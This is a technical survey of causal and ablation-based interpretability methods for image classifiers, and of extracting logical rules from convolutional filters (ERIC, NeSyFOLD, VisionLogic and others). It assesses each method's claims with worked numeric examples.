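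Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) argued in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that average performance hides what units do. They silenced a unit that responds to beds in an AlexNet trained on scenes. Accuracy over all 365 categories fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, silencing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points. A unit's selectivity predicted the largest drop in any category fairly well.

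Picking the worst of 365 categories, with 200 test photographs in each, will turn up some drops by chance, but chance doesn't explain why the categories that lost accuracy match what the unit responds to. Silencing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy most for waterfalls, by 50 points, and also lowered it for fountains and hot springs. The two results are compatible, and the single-category result is more informative about what a filter is for.

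*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that gains in some categories can cancel losses in others, leaving the overall figure unchanged. It also points out that silencing a selective unit shows whether the trained network uses that unit's selectivity, but not whether the network had to learn selective units to work well. Testing the latter takes a different experiment, such as adding a penalty during training, as Leavitt and Morcos did.

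Smaller studies also find that filters differ a lot in importance. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found some units that matter for most categories, some that matter for a few, and some whose removal makes no difference. Removing a unit may make no difference because the unit is useless or because another unit does the same job.

### When two filters do the same job

Suppose a score is the larger of two filters' activations, and both are 3. Silencing either filter leaves the score at 3, but silencing both lowers it to 0. Someone who tests filters one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network uses neither.

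The gradient doesn't help here. If the activations are 3 and 2.9, the score's gradient is 1 for the larger filter and 0 for the other. Attribution patching predicts that silencing the larger filter will lower the score by 3, but the score falls by only 0.1.

One remedy is to remove filters in groups. Zhou and colleagues did this greedily, at each step silencing the remaining unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on a chosen category. Silencing five units lowered a category's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and silencing ten lowered it by more than 40. Silencing the same number of random units had a negligible effect. A greedy search can still miss a pair like the one above, because removing either filter alone appears harmless.

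Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested groups both ways, by removing them and by keeping nothing else. They used a VGG16 trained on scenes and measured how well it separates one category from all the others, so that guessing gives 50%. For "ski resort", they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by the damage each one did alone, using training photographs, and then tested on new ones:

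| Units silenced | "Ski resort" accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

The four most important units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Silencing all 20 only lowered accuracy over all categories from 53.3% to 52.6%. The other 492 units were nearly irrelevant to ski resorts, but silencing them cut accuracy over all categories to 2.1%. The pattern held on average across all 365 categories.

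Bau and colleagues then intervened on a network that generates pictures of churches. A "tree unit" in this network helps to draw trees instead of detecting them. Silencing 20 tree units removed more than half of the tree pixels, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 door units could put a door where a window had been, but not in the sky or on a tree. A unit's effect depends on what else is in the picture, so one number can't summarise it.

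### Newer group interventions

Choosing which filters to remove is harder when a network has many thousands. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, start from each channel's contribution to the output instead of its activation. They compute contributions by adding up gradients as the activations go from a baseline to their actual values, so the contributions sum to the score. A very active channel can have a negative contribution, which you couldn't tell from its activation alone.

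They computed contributions for ResNet-50 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and trained an autoencoder to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together. For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels in a layer, chosen from the two most relevant groups, greatly reduced accuracy on that category but had little effect on the others. With only the chosen channels kept, the network recognised black widows and little else. Across the 1,000 categories, choosing channels by their contributions required fewer channels than a similar method based on activations.

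The paper slightly overstates its case when it describes contributions as a direct causal measure. For the two filters at 3 and 2.9, calculating contributions from zero assigns the whole score to the larger one, although silencing it would lower the score by only 0.1. Actually removing filters gives better evidence of what they cause.

*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether amplifying filters is enough to produce a label. For each of 90 pairs of categories, it takes eight filters associated with the target category and amplifies their activations in photographs of the other one. The label switched to the target in 76.3% of 270 trials, compared with 6.7% when the eight filters were chosen at random, so the switches weren't just the effect of a large disturbance. But the amplification strengths were 30, 50 and 70, far beyond anything a photograph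 is likely to produce. The result therefore shows that these filters can change the label, but not how they normally affect it. To address this, the paper also silences filters on ordinary photographs.

### Sharing out the credit

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause accounts for redundancy. In one version, an event is a cause of an outcome if changing it would have changed the outcome, possibly after changing some other things first. In the example with two equal filters, silencing either one makes the other decisive, so both are causes. A related measure, responsibility, is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other changes needed. Each filter here has a responsibility of ½, while a filter that is decisive without other changes has a responsibility of 1.

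*CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024) adapts this definition to filters but leaves out the part about other changes. A filter in the last convolutional layer is a cause of the label if silencing it alone lowers the label's probability, and its score is the size of the drop. Neither of the equal filters would count as a cause under this test.

*CausAdv* is meant to detect images with adversarial changes. Debbi picks the most confidently classified photograph of each category as a prototype and compares its filter scores with those of a new image. In VGG16, 4,211 of 6,000 normal photographs had their true category among the five best-matching prototypes. For one kind of attack, the wrong category that the attack produced was among the five best matches for only 514 of 6,000 images. The difference is clear, but a detector based on this test would wrongly flag about 30% of normal photographs.

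Another attack, which alters the image in many small steps, left no filter with a positive score. Debbi takes this as a sign that the image has no causal features, but it may be an effect of the measure. If the attack pushes the wrong label's probability very close to 100%, silencing one filter could lower that label's score considerably without visibly changing the probability. Measuring the change in the label's score would distinguish the two explanations.

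Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *SUNY*, keep two questions separate. How much does the probability fall without these filters, and how much of it remains with only these filters? For a set of filters *S* out of all the filters *F*, with *p* the original probability of the category,

$$\text{necessity}(S) = \frac{p - p(do(\text{remove } S))}{p}, \qquad \text{sufficiency}(S) = \frac{p(do(\text{keep only } S))}{p}$$

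They then divide the result among the filters with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages how much a filter adds to each possible group of the others. Suppose that the probability follows the larger of two equal filters, A and B. Each filter has a necessity of 0 on its own, and the pair has a necessity of 1. A adds 0 to an empty group and 1 to B, so its share is ½, as is B's. These shares are sensible, but in practice the method would probably give both filters 0. To save time, it first keeps only the filters that look most necessary on their own and gives the rest a value of 0.

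*SUNY* can do the same with regions of the image and draws the results as heatmaps. For a photograph labelled "dog sled", the sled was the necessary part and the dog the sufficient one. In another example, a network mistook a belted kingfisher for a ringed kingfisher. The sufficient regions were the head and neck, which look alike in both species. The necessary region was the red belly, a feature of ringed kingfishers that was easy to see in that photograph. A plain heatmap would show which regions the network was sensitive to, but not which of them look alike in both species and which decided the prediction.

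Xuan and colleagues compare methods by deleting the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest, or adding them back, and tracking the class probability. *SUNY* did best in most comparisons with seven other methods, but often by a small margin. On ImageNet with VGG16, its average probability during deletion was 0.1005, against 0.1070 for the next best method (lower is better).

### Causal models built over filters

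*Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference* (Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues, 2018) fits a simplified causal model to the network. It makes each filter a variable and treats every filter in the previous layer as its cause. Because a filter outputs a map of activations, the paper reduces each map to a single number, the square root of the sum of the squared activations. It then fits an equation that predicts this number from the numbers in the previous layer. The training data include runs with a random 10% of the filters in a layer silenced, so that the equations are fitted to interventions too.

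The model was checked by running CIFAR-10 photographs through the equations instead of the network. The last column below is the difference between the two accuracies, and the two classifiers must disagree on at least that share of images.

| Network | Network's accuracy | Causal model's accuracy | Smallest possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 91.0% | 90.2% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-32 | 92.4% | 72.7% | 19.7% |
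| LeNet-5 | 70.6% | 83.0% | 12.4% |

Narendra and colleagues call these accuracies satisfactory, which seems fair for VGG19. But for LeNet-5, a small early network, the causal model is more accurate than the network it is supposed to explain. This is a bad sign, because a faithful copy would make the same mistakes.

They also tried reducing each filter's output to one bit. A full table of probabilities for a filter with 256 such causes would need 2²⁵⁶ rows, about 10⁷⁷, so they fitted classifiers instead. The best classifiers predicted individual filters with an average accuracy of 98.7%, but chained together they did worse than random guessing. They attribute this to the information lost in reducing a map to a bit. Errors that build up from layer to layer may also have contributed.

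The model's main use was to rank VGG19's filters by how much accuracy falls when each one is set to zero. The paper presents this as taking less computation than removing parts and retraining. But researchers can set a filter to zero in the network itself, without retraining, and measure the exact drop in accuracy. A fitted model is therefore useful here only if it is easier to understand than the network, and one with every filter as a variable is not much easier.

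Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) argue in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* that a causal model of every neuron is correct but useless to a person, who wants to ask about heads and feet. They insert autoencoders at three or four depths of a network to compress its activations into a few dozen maps that are meant to be readable. A strong penalty keeps the network's output nearly the same after the compression. They silence each map at random with a probability of 0.1, record the downstream effects, reduce each map to "high" or "low", and fit a probabilistic causal model to the results.

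The measure compares the probability of an output after setting a concept with its probability without intervention. Suppose a network outputs "pedestrian" for 50% of photographs, and for 70% when the concept is set to "high". On a photograph where the concept is high, its effect is 0.2. In a VGG16 trained to detect pedestrians, a map that seemed to follow a person's outline had an average effect of 0.097, and one that seemed to follow feet had an effect of 0.0007. The largest effect was 0.175. People named the maps by looking at similar images, and the researchers tuned the penalties until the maps looked reasonable, so it is less certain that feet don't matter than that the map labeled "feet" doesn't.

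In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues (2024) intervene on connections instead of activations. They start from one category's output and cut its connections from each unit in the previous layer. If the category's score falls by a statistically significant amount over a set of photographs, they count the unit as critical. They repeat this layer by layer, moving backward and cutting only the connections that lead to critical units. The result is a graph of critical units from the early layers to the label.

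They repeated the search 1,000 times on four ImageNet networks, weakening the connections by random amounts instead of cutting them. Between 98% and 100% of the units appeared in every run. This shows that the strength of the intervention hardly affects which units the test picks, but not that it picks the right ones. At the 5% significance level they used, about 26 out of 512 filters with no effect would pass by chance. The better evidence comes from separate test photographs, where silencing less than 20% of the critical units sharply reduced accuracy on the category. Even silencing half of them affected at most 3.8% of the network's units. The researchers say the graphs are for experts and don't give ordinary users concepts they can interpret.

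### Activations that no photograph produces

Ablating a filter can put a network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Suppose two filters A and B have equal activations on every photograph, and a unit in the next layer outputs max(0, A − B). The unit then outputs 0 on every photograph. If both activations are 3 and a researcher sets B to zero, the unit outputs 3 and could change the label. The researcher would then report an effect of B that depends on a unit no photograph activates.

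Other replacement values only partly solve this. If B's average is 2, setting it to 2 still makes the unit output 1. Copying B from another photograph also breaks the match between A and B. Copying both would preserve the match, but the experiment would no longer isolate B.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, and it distinguishes harmless cases from pernicious ones. If the next layer only adds A and B, an unusual combination of the two is harmless because a normal photograph could easily produce the same sum. In the example with max(0, A − B), such a combination is pernicious. Which case applies depends on the layers above, so a researcher can't tell from the replacement value alone.

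This was one of Harradon and colleagues' reasons for silencing maps inside an autoencoder. They expected the decoder to turn the altered code back into activations with normal relationships between channels. That's plausible for small changes, but they don't report measuring how natural the decoded activations were.

### Later layers that make up for a loss

Redundancy can also appear only after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues tested a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts that ask for facts. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, which moves information between words, a later layer often influenced the answer more, and layers that normally lower the answer's score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

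Interventions can separate a component's total effect from its direct effect. To measure the total effect, the researcher changes the component and lets every later layer respond. To measure the direct effect, the researcher changes it and holds every other component at its original value. Suppose the output is *x* plus a backup. Normally *x* is 3 and the backup is 0, but silencing *x* raises the backup to 3. Silencing *x* then has a total effect of 0 and a direct effect of 3. An ordinary ablation measures only the total effect, so a result near zero doesn't mean that a component is unimportant.

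This evidence comes from one language model, so convolutional networks may not compensate to the same degree. But ResNets, like that model, add each block's output to a running total. McGrath and colleagues cite earlier work in which ResNet image classifiers behaved like a collection of shallower networks, and many of their layers did not depend on one another.

### Which variables, and causes of what

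A network's equations don't determine which quantities to intervene on. Harradon and colleagues imagine inserting two extra layers that cancel each other out, so that the output stays the same. The activations between these layers could be almost any mixture of the original ones. Every intervention on the new activations would be a valid experiment, but would usually give different effects from the same intervention on the original filters. Treating the two equal filters above as one variable gives a simple and correct answer, while treating them separately gives each an effect of zero. Researchers therefore need a reason for choosing their variables beyond being able to intervene on them.

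Silencing a filter also differs from changing the photograph. When the snow unit in the ski-resort network is silenced, the network can still use the trees, the light and other units' responses to snow. Painting the snow out of the photograph changes all the units' responses to snow. Silencing one unit therefore tests its role within the network, but provides little information about how much the network relies on snow overall.

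Neither experiment shows what makes a place a ski resort. If covering a ruler changes a network's diagnosis of a mole, the ruler affects the diagnosis but not the mole. Karimi therefore separates the model of the network from the model of the world. An ablation can answer questions about the network, such as which filters it uses, but not questions about the world, such as why most successful job applicants in a dataset are men.

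### Whether every explanation has to be causal

Karimi argues that researchers disagree about explanations because they haven't agreed on what a correct one should match, and he proposes the true causal model as that standard. He sorts the usual requests for explanation into six questions about the data, how the model works and particular decisions. He proves that someone with the true causal model can answer all six, and that any different model gives at least one wrong answer.

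The second result depends heavily on Karimi's assumption that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. It follows almost immediately that a wrong model gives a wrong answer somewhere. He also defines a complete and accurate answer as the one that the true model gives. He replies that this isn't circular, because it sets an ideal for practical methods to approach, like the best possible classifier in statistics, which people rarely have but can still compare their methods against. That's a fair defence of the definition, but the theorems give no independent reason to believe that good explanations are causal.

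Karimi also concedes that he replaces one hard problem with another. The number of samples needed to learn the causes behind a dataset can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and several models may fit the same observations. This objection is much weaker for a network's own filters, because researchers have the equations that compute them. He describes the study of networks' internal mechanisms as a case where exact causal discovery has succeeded, but with billions of low-level nodes that people can't follow. The main task is then to group those nodes into variables that people understand.

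Another objection is that people think about objects, forces and materials, not equations over variables. They ask questions like "what if that object hadn't been there?", which a structural causal model can express only after someone has chosen the variables and decided what takes the object's place. Karimi suggests layered models as a response and says the question is still open.

He also accepts that explanations based on correlation may be enough for finding patterns, biases or anomalies, as long as nobody needs to intervene. He thinks even an imperfect causal model is more useful for high-stakes decisions.

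## Turning filter activations into logical rules

Researchers have tried to turn neural networks into rules since at least the 1990s, when networks were small enough that a person might hope to read all the rules. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) describes two main approaches from that period. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and look for rules that link its inputs to its outputs. Decompositional methods write rules for individual parts, such as single neurons, so that together the rules explain the whole network.

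Some of the earliest methods produced M-of-N rules, which hold when at least M of N listed conditions are true. These suit neural networks because a unit adds up evidence, so many different combinations of inputs can activate it. For example, if every pixel is 0 or 1, the vertical-edge filter's activation is at least 2 exactly when five or more of six conditions hold. The conditions are that each of the three pixels on the right is white and each of the three on the left is black. Without the M-of-N form, this takes six rules with five conditions each.

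The match is exact only because the pixels are black or white. If pixels above 0.5 count as white, and the left-column pixels are 0.4 and the right-column pixels are 0.6, all six conditions hold but the activation is only 0.6.

d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues (2019), in *Neural-Symbolic Computing*, list the four criteria that guided this early work: accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Comprehensibility usually comes down to counting rules or conditions. Researchers have used "consistency" in different ways. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, calls a set of rules consistent if they don't contradict each other. The early searches through combinations of conditions did not scale to modern networks, and interest faded until researchers began to extract rules from particular layers.

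Accuracy and fidelity are easy to confuse. Accuracy is how often the rules give the correct label, and fidelity is how often they give the same label as the network. Ngan, d'Avila Garcez and Townsend (2022), in *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, extracted rules from a VGG16 that labels faces as male or female. The network was right on 93.0% of photographs and the rules on 87.3%, and the two agreed on 91.1%. With only two labels, these three figures determine the rest:

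| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rules right | 85.7% | 1.6% |
| Rules wrong | 7.3% | 5.4% |

The rules repeat about three quarters of the network's mistakes. A good explanation should do this, although it would be a fault in a classifier.

### From a channel to true or false

ERIC stands for Extracting Relations Inferred from Convolutions. Its first task is to turn a filter's output, which is a whole map of graded activations, into a statement that is either true or false. This is binarisation. For each image *i* and filter *k*, ERIC adds up the absolute values of the activations in the channel *A*, which gives a single number called the L1 norm. The threshold is the average norm over the *n* training images:

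$$\theta_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert A_{i,k}\rVert_1, \qquad \text{filter } k \text{ is active on image } i \text{ if } \lVert A_{i,k}\rVert_1 > \theta_k$$

Suppose a filter has norms of 8 and 6 on two photographs of forests, and 4 and 2 on two photographs of streets. With a threshold of 5, the filter is active on both forests and neither street. The rule "if the filter is active, then forest" is right on all four.

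But binarisation treats 8 and 6 as the same, and 6 and 4 as opposites, although the gaps are equal. If the later layers output "forest" only when the norm is above 7, the network labels the second forest a street. No rule based on this filter's true-or-false value can reproduce this mistake, because the value is "true" for both forests.

Taking the norm already discards the position of each activation. A norm of 8 could come from one activation of 8, perhaps on a single tree, or from activations of 2 at four positions. In VGG16's last convolutional layer, the 512 filters output 25,088 numbers after pooling, and ERIC reduces these to 512 true-or-false values.

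The threshold also depends on the mix of training images. If the training set contained three copies of each forest photograph and one of each street, the average norm would be 6. The forest with a norm of 6 would no longer be above the threshold, so the filter would be classed as inactive on it, even though the network and the photograph had not changed.

### Growing and trimming the rules

After binarisation, ERIC has a table with a row for each training image, a column for each filter and the network's own label for the image. It uses this table to grow a decision tree, which sorts images by asking one yes-or-no question after another. At each step, it chooses the question that leaves the purest groups, as measured by the Gini index. If *p* is the share of a group that has a given label,

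$$\text{Gini} = 1 - \sum_{\text{labels}} p^2$$

The four photographs start with an index of 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. Splitting them by whether the forest filter is active gives two pure groups, each with an index of 0. A filter that is active on one forest and one street would leave both groups at 0.5, so the tree would use the forest filter. The tree continues splitting within each group up to a set depth and stops early if a branch would hold less than 1% of its parent's images.

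Each path from the top of the tree to an end becomes a rule, which can include inactive filters as well as active ones. ERIC then simplifies the rules. For example, it replaces "if A and B, then forest" and "if A and not B, then forest" with "if A, then forest", because B makes no difference.

Finally, for each filter in the rules, a person looks at the ten training images that give it the highest norm and chooses a word for it. This is the dataset examples method, and it has the weaknesses of looking only at the strongest activations. It also gives each filter only one label, which doesn't suit polysemantic filters.

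To classify a new photograph, the program runs the network up to the chosen layer, binarises the channels and applies the rules in place of the remaining layers.

### ERIC on road scenes

Townsend and colleagues trained VGG16 networks on photographs from Places. They chose five scenes (desert road, driveway, forest road, highway and street) and trained a separate network for each of the ten possible sets of three. The rules came from the last convolutional layer, which gave the best results, using trees up to five levels deep. These are three of the ten sets, with accuracy on test photographs:

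| Scenes | Network | Rules | Number of rules | Total conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert road, forest road, street | 94.7% | 90.3% | 25 | 127 |
| Desert road, forest road, highway | 81.5% | 81.4% | 36 | 196 |
| Driveway, forest road, street | 90.9% | 69.6% | 33 | 181 |

The first set had the most accurate rules, and the last had the biggest loss of accuracy. Across all ten, the rules lost about 10 points on average. For the set with highways, the rules were almost as accurate as the network, but the two could still disagree on up to 37% of the photographs if they made their mistakes on different ones. A large loss of accuracy, as in the last set, therefore shows that the rules are a poor copy of the network, but showing that they are a good copy requires measuring fidelity, which is how often the two agree.

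One rule for the first set is that a crowd and no grass means a street. Another is that grass and no trees means a desert road. These rules are sensible for the only three kinds of place the network had seen. As Townsend and colleagues point out, nobody would reason like this in general, since there are crowds in deserts and grass in fields.

They also found photographs that the network and the rules got wrong in the same way. For example, both labelled a forest road with people and no grass as a street. The rule offers an explanation that a user could check by editing the people out of the photograph. However, these are selected examples, and two classifiers can make the same mistake for different reasons.

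The rules also reduce the work of explaining filters. The best program uses only 33 of the layer's 512 filters, so a researcher can start by looking at pictures of those.

Deeper trees made the rules more accurate and more faithful, but also longer. Their total length grows much faster when ERIC explains more than one layer. The rules for layer 13 use that layer's filters as conditions, so explaining those filters requires rules based on the filters of layer 12, and so on down. If each of 33 filters needed five rules with four conditions each, one extra layer would add 660 conditions to the original 127. Townsend and colleagues extended the rules down to layer 8, using a stricter stopping condition to limit growth. The program still grew exponentially with the number of layers, and accuracy fell.

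### Rules for one layer at a time

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, avoid these growing errors by extracting rules from each layer separately. The rules for each layer take the network's real activations as inputs, so errors don't carry over from one layer to the next. This measures how well rules can describe each layer, but it doesn't produce a set of rules that could run without the network.

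The method writes one M-of-N rule for each unit. It first chooses a threshold for the unit, the one that reduces uncertainty about the network's output the most, and then a threshold for each of the unit's inputs. It ranks the inputs by the size of their weights and tries every M-of-N rule on the top N of them. The ranking makes the search fast, but when inputs are correlated it can miss the best rule. Each rule *R* receives a score that combines its error *E* with its complexity *C*:

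$$L(R) = E(R) + \beta\, C(R), \qquad C(R) = \frac{\log\left[M\binom{N}{M}\right]}{\log(\text{largest possible value})}$$

The error is how often the rule gives the wrong true-or-false state for the unit. The number inside the brackets is the number of conditions needed to write the rule in ordinary if-then form, which is 30 for the edge filter's 5-of-6 rule. The largest value for a filter with nine inputs is 630, so the rule's complexity is log 30 / log 630, or about 0.53.

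A higher *β* favours shorter rules. For one unit in a network that classifies pictures of clothing, the method found a 5-of-13 rule. A moderate penalty reduced it to 3-of-4, and a heavy penalty reduced it to a single condition, which had about five times the error of the 5-of-13 rule.

The results differed a lot between layers. In a network trained on handwritten digits, rules for the final classifying layer matched the network 98.7% of the time with a complexity of only 0.06. Each output unit corresponds to one of ten digits, so a rule that the unit is never active would be right about 90% of the time. The 98.7% is therefore less impressive than it seems, but it is still good for such short rules.

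The hidden layers were harder to describe with rules. In a similar network with a different activation function, fairly short rules for the second layer were wrong 6.6% of the time, and the 128-unit layer after it was much harder. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that many inputs are too weak to include in a rule but matter when added together. For example, if a unit has one input with a weight of 1 and a hundred with weights of 0.02, the small ones can contribute twice as much as the large one, but a short rule can't include them all.

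They tentatively conclude that extracting rules from hidden layers may be impractical. Their search covers only one kind of rule and uses a shortcut, so a better search might give better results. ERIC's growth when it chains layers is separate evidence that such extraction may be impractical, from a different method and a bigger network.

### Rules with exceptions

People often state a general rule and then list exceptions, as in "birds fly, unless they are penguins". *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) uses rules of this kind to shorten the explanation. It binarises the last convolutional layer much as ERIC does, but replaces the decision tree with the learning algorithm FOLD-SE-M, which looks for conditions that cover many images of a category and few images of other categories. If a rule still covers some of those other images, the algorithm swaps the roles of the two groups and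 learns a rule for the exceptions in the same way.

A finished rule might classify a photograph as a bathroom if the bathtub filter is active and the bed filter is not, unless exception 1 applies. Another rule defines exception 1. The program checks the rules in order and uses the first that fits, so a later rule doesn't need to state that the earlier ones failed, whereas each path through a decision tree has to repeat all of its conditions.

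NeSyFOLD also has a more flexible threshold:

$$\theta_k = \alpha \cdot \text{mean} + \gamma \cdot \text{standard deviation}$$

The norm here is the square root of the sum of the squared activations, *α* is 0.6 and *γ* is 0.7. For norms of 8, 6, 4 and 2, the threshold would be about 4.6. A street with a norm of 4.8 would count as active here but not in ERIC.

Padalkar and colleagues compared their rules with ERIC's published results, using indoor scenes from Places and a set of traffic signs. ERIC's code is proprietary, so they could not run it on their own networks.

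| Categories | Network's accuracy | NeSyFOLD fidelity | ERIC fidelity | NeSyFOLD conditions | ERIC conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 97% | 93% | 89% | 28 | 52 |
| 3 rooms | 94% | 85% | 82% | 49 | 118 |
| 5 rooms | 85% | 67% | 65% | 131 | 171 |
| 10 rooms | 70% | 46% | 39% | 131 | 208 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 75% | 73% | 418 | 626 |

NeSyFOLD's rules are consistently shorter than ERIC's. On ERIC's best set of scenes, they have 26 conditions instead of 127 and are slightly more accurate, although some of the gain in accuracy may come from the network, which was pretrained on ImageNet.

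The more serious problem is that both methods get worse quickly as categories are added. With ten types of room, NeSyFOLD's rules disagree with the network more often than they agree. Padalkar and colleagues explain that more categories require more filters, so binarisation loses more. The number of categories can't be the only factor, because the rules do much better on 43 types of traffic sign than on ten types of room. Traffic signs have sharp, distinctive shapes, while offices and home offices contain much the same furniture.

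NeSyFOLD also labels filters automatically, using a method similar to Network Dissection. It keeps every name that scores close to the best one, rather than only the top name. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, the filter might be labelled "cabinets1_door1". When Padalkar and colleagues allowed more names per filter, the labels fitted new images more often, partly because a longer list of names is easier to match.

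### A few features per image

ERIC and NeSyFOLD produce one set of rules for a whole network, which becomes difficult with far fewer categories than ImageNet's 1,000. *VISIONLOGIC* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) handles all 1,000 by starting from individual predictions. It uses only the features that the network's last layer adds up to get its scores. In ResNet-50, these are the 2,048 channel averages.

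For each image, VisionLogic ranks the features by how much they add to the winning category's score, then adds them back one at a time until that category is ahead. Suppose the first feature adds 5 to "forest" and 6 to "street", the second adds 2 to "forest" only, and the third adds 1 to "forest" only. After one feature "street" leads by 6 to 5, and after two "forest" leads by 7 to 6. The method stops there, so the explanation is the first two features.

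It then turns each selected feature into a predicate, with a separate threshold for each category. The threshold is the feature's lowest activation among the training images of that category for which the method selected it. In the forest example, a filter selected for both forest images, with activations of 8 and 6, would get a threshold of 6.

These explanations are short. The median number of selected features per image was one for ResNet-50, four for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and three and seven for two transformers. Some features recur across many categories. One ConvNeXt feature was selected for at least 1% of the training images in each of 534 categories.

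The method keeps adding features until they give the network's own label, so the selected features always match it. Geng and colleagues don't use the predicates to assign labels independently, so the method has no accuracy comparable to ERIC's. They do test the thresholds on new images, where between 97.4% and 98.9% of the selected features that had a threshold for that category passed it.

That figure is high, but a threshold set at the minimum is easy to pass, because one training image with an unusually low activation can lower it for the whole category. The predicates are often true even when the feature plays no part in the explanation. In one category, a transformer feature counted as active on 78.1% of images, but the method selected it on only 10.0%.

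VisionLogic's most distinctive feature is its method for finding what a predicate responds to. It uses a heatmap to propose a region of the photograph, blurs that region and runs the network again. If the predicate becomes false, the method accepts the region. Otherwise, it tries a larger one. Because this is an intervention on the image, it provides causal evidence that something in the region keeps the feature above its threshold. However, the blur itself can disturb the network, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, and a large enough region will usually include more than the part that matters.

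In a test of VisionLogic's explanations, 465 people studied example images, with or without explanations, and then guessed the network's label for new images. For telling huskies from wolves, where the network had a bias that people could discover, those who had seen VisionLogic's regions were right 25% more often than those who had seen no explanation. The improvement was 10% for otters and beavers, and the explanations didn't help for two kinds of fox. This is better evidence of usefulness than most rule-extraction papers offer, though it tests the highlighted regions more than the logical rules.

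Keeping a few features and setting the rest to zero can show that those features are sufficient for a label, but not that they are necessary. Even if one feature can produce a ResNet label by itself, the label might remain without it if several others would also be enough. Short explanations can also leave out what a user most wants to know. Geng and colleagues found a ResNet feature that often responds to the beaks of several species, including jays and vultures. An explanation that mentions only the beak doesn't explain why the network chose "jay" rather than "vulture".

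### Rules about regions of the image

The pedagogical approach also survives, and it has the advantage of working on commercial models that outsiders can't look inside. Zhao, Chen and Xu (2026), in *FocaLogic*, divide a photograph into regions such as a dog, a ball and the grass. They remove regions one at a time, keep every version on which the label stays the same and repeat until they can remove nothing more. The remaining sets of regions are then combined into one expression. If the network needs regions 1, 2, 3 and 5, or 1, 2, 3 and 6, or just 1 and 4, the result is

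$$I_1 \wedge \big(I_4 \vee (I_2 \wedge I_3 \wedge (I_5 \vee I_6))\big)$$

Region 1 is always needed, together with either region 4, or regions 2 and 3 plus one of 5 and 6. A heatmap could mark all six regions but couldn't show which of them can replace each other.

Zhao and colleagues also measure how much of the area the network needed belongs to the labelled object. The average was 72% for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 18% for one they had trained on deliberately biased pictures, although its accuracy fell only from 83% to 70%. Such rules can therefore reveal that a network relies on the background. But each expression applies to one photograph and contains no filters, so it can't show how the network combines the regions.

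*NEUROLOGIC* (2025) returns to rules about whole sets of inputs and extends them to transformers. It separates choosing predicates from connecting them to visible things, so researchers can use different methods for each.

### How much of the network the rules explain

ERIC replaces everything above VGG16's last convolutional layer with 25 rules. In a standard VGG16 with three outputs, the fully connected layers at the top hold about 120 million of the network's roughly 134 million weights, or almost 90%.

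That count is misleading because the 13 convolutional layers do most of the recognition. They use the pixels to compute the activation of a filter that responds to crowds, and the rules start from that activation. The rules therefore don't explain why the network detected a crowd in a photograph of a hedge. The results of applying ERIC to lower layers, and Odense and d'Avila Garcez's results for hidden layers, suggest that longer lists of rules won't easily fix this.

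It's still useful to explain only the top of a network. A user who wants to know whether a classifier relies on crowds to recognise streets can learn a lot from the last step, as long as "crowd" describes the filter well. A person can also read all 25 rules and notice one that looks wrong.

### Fidelity is not mechanism

A rule can agree with a network on every photograph and still misdescribe how the network reaches its labels. In the small street classifier, filter B determines nearly every label and filter A almost none, but both are active on the same 50 photographs, so their columns are identical after binarisation with ERIC's threshold. A decision tree trained only on this table has no basis for choosing between them and could produce "if A is active, then street", with a fidelity of 100%.

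With A silenced, the rule predicts that none of the 100 photographs is a street, but the network still labels 49 of them "street", so the rule's fidelity falls to 51%. The rule "if B is active, then street" would pass a similar test if B were silenced instead, because the network would also label nothing a street. Researchers could test any set of extracted rules this way by silencing each filter in the rules, applying the rules to the changed activations and measuring fidelity again. The fidelity figures above for ERIC and NeSyFOLD do not come from such a test.

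Fidelity also depends on the images used to measure it. Odense and d'Avila Garcez altered 1,000 images of digits so that their network misclassified every one. Their rules for the final layer classified 376 of them correctly, so the rules and the network disagreed on more than a third of these images. The same kind of rule had matched the network almost perfectly on ordinary digits. The researchers suggest that rules might make networks more robust, which is plausible, but this disagreement is a serious limitation for anyone extracting rules to understand how a network fails.

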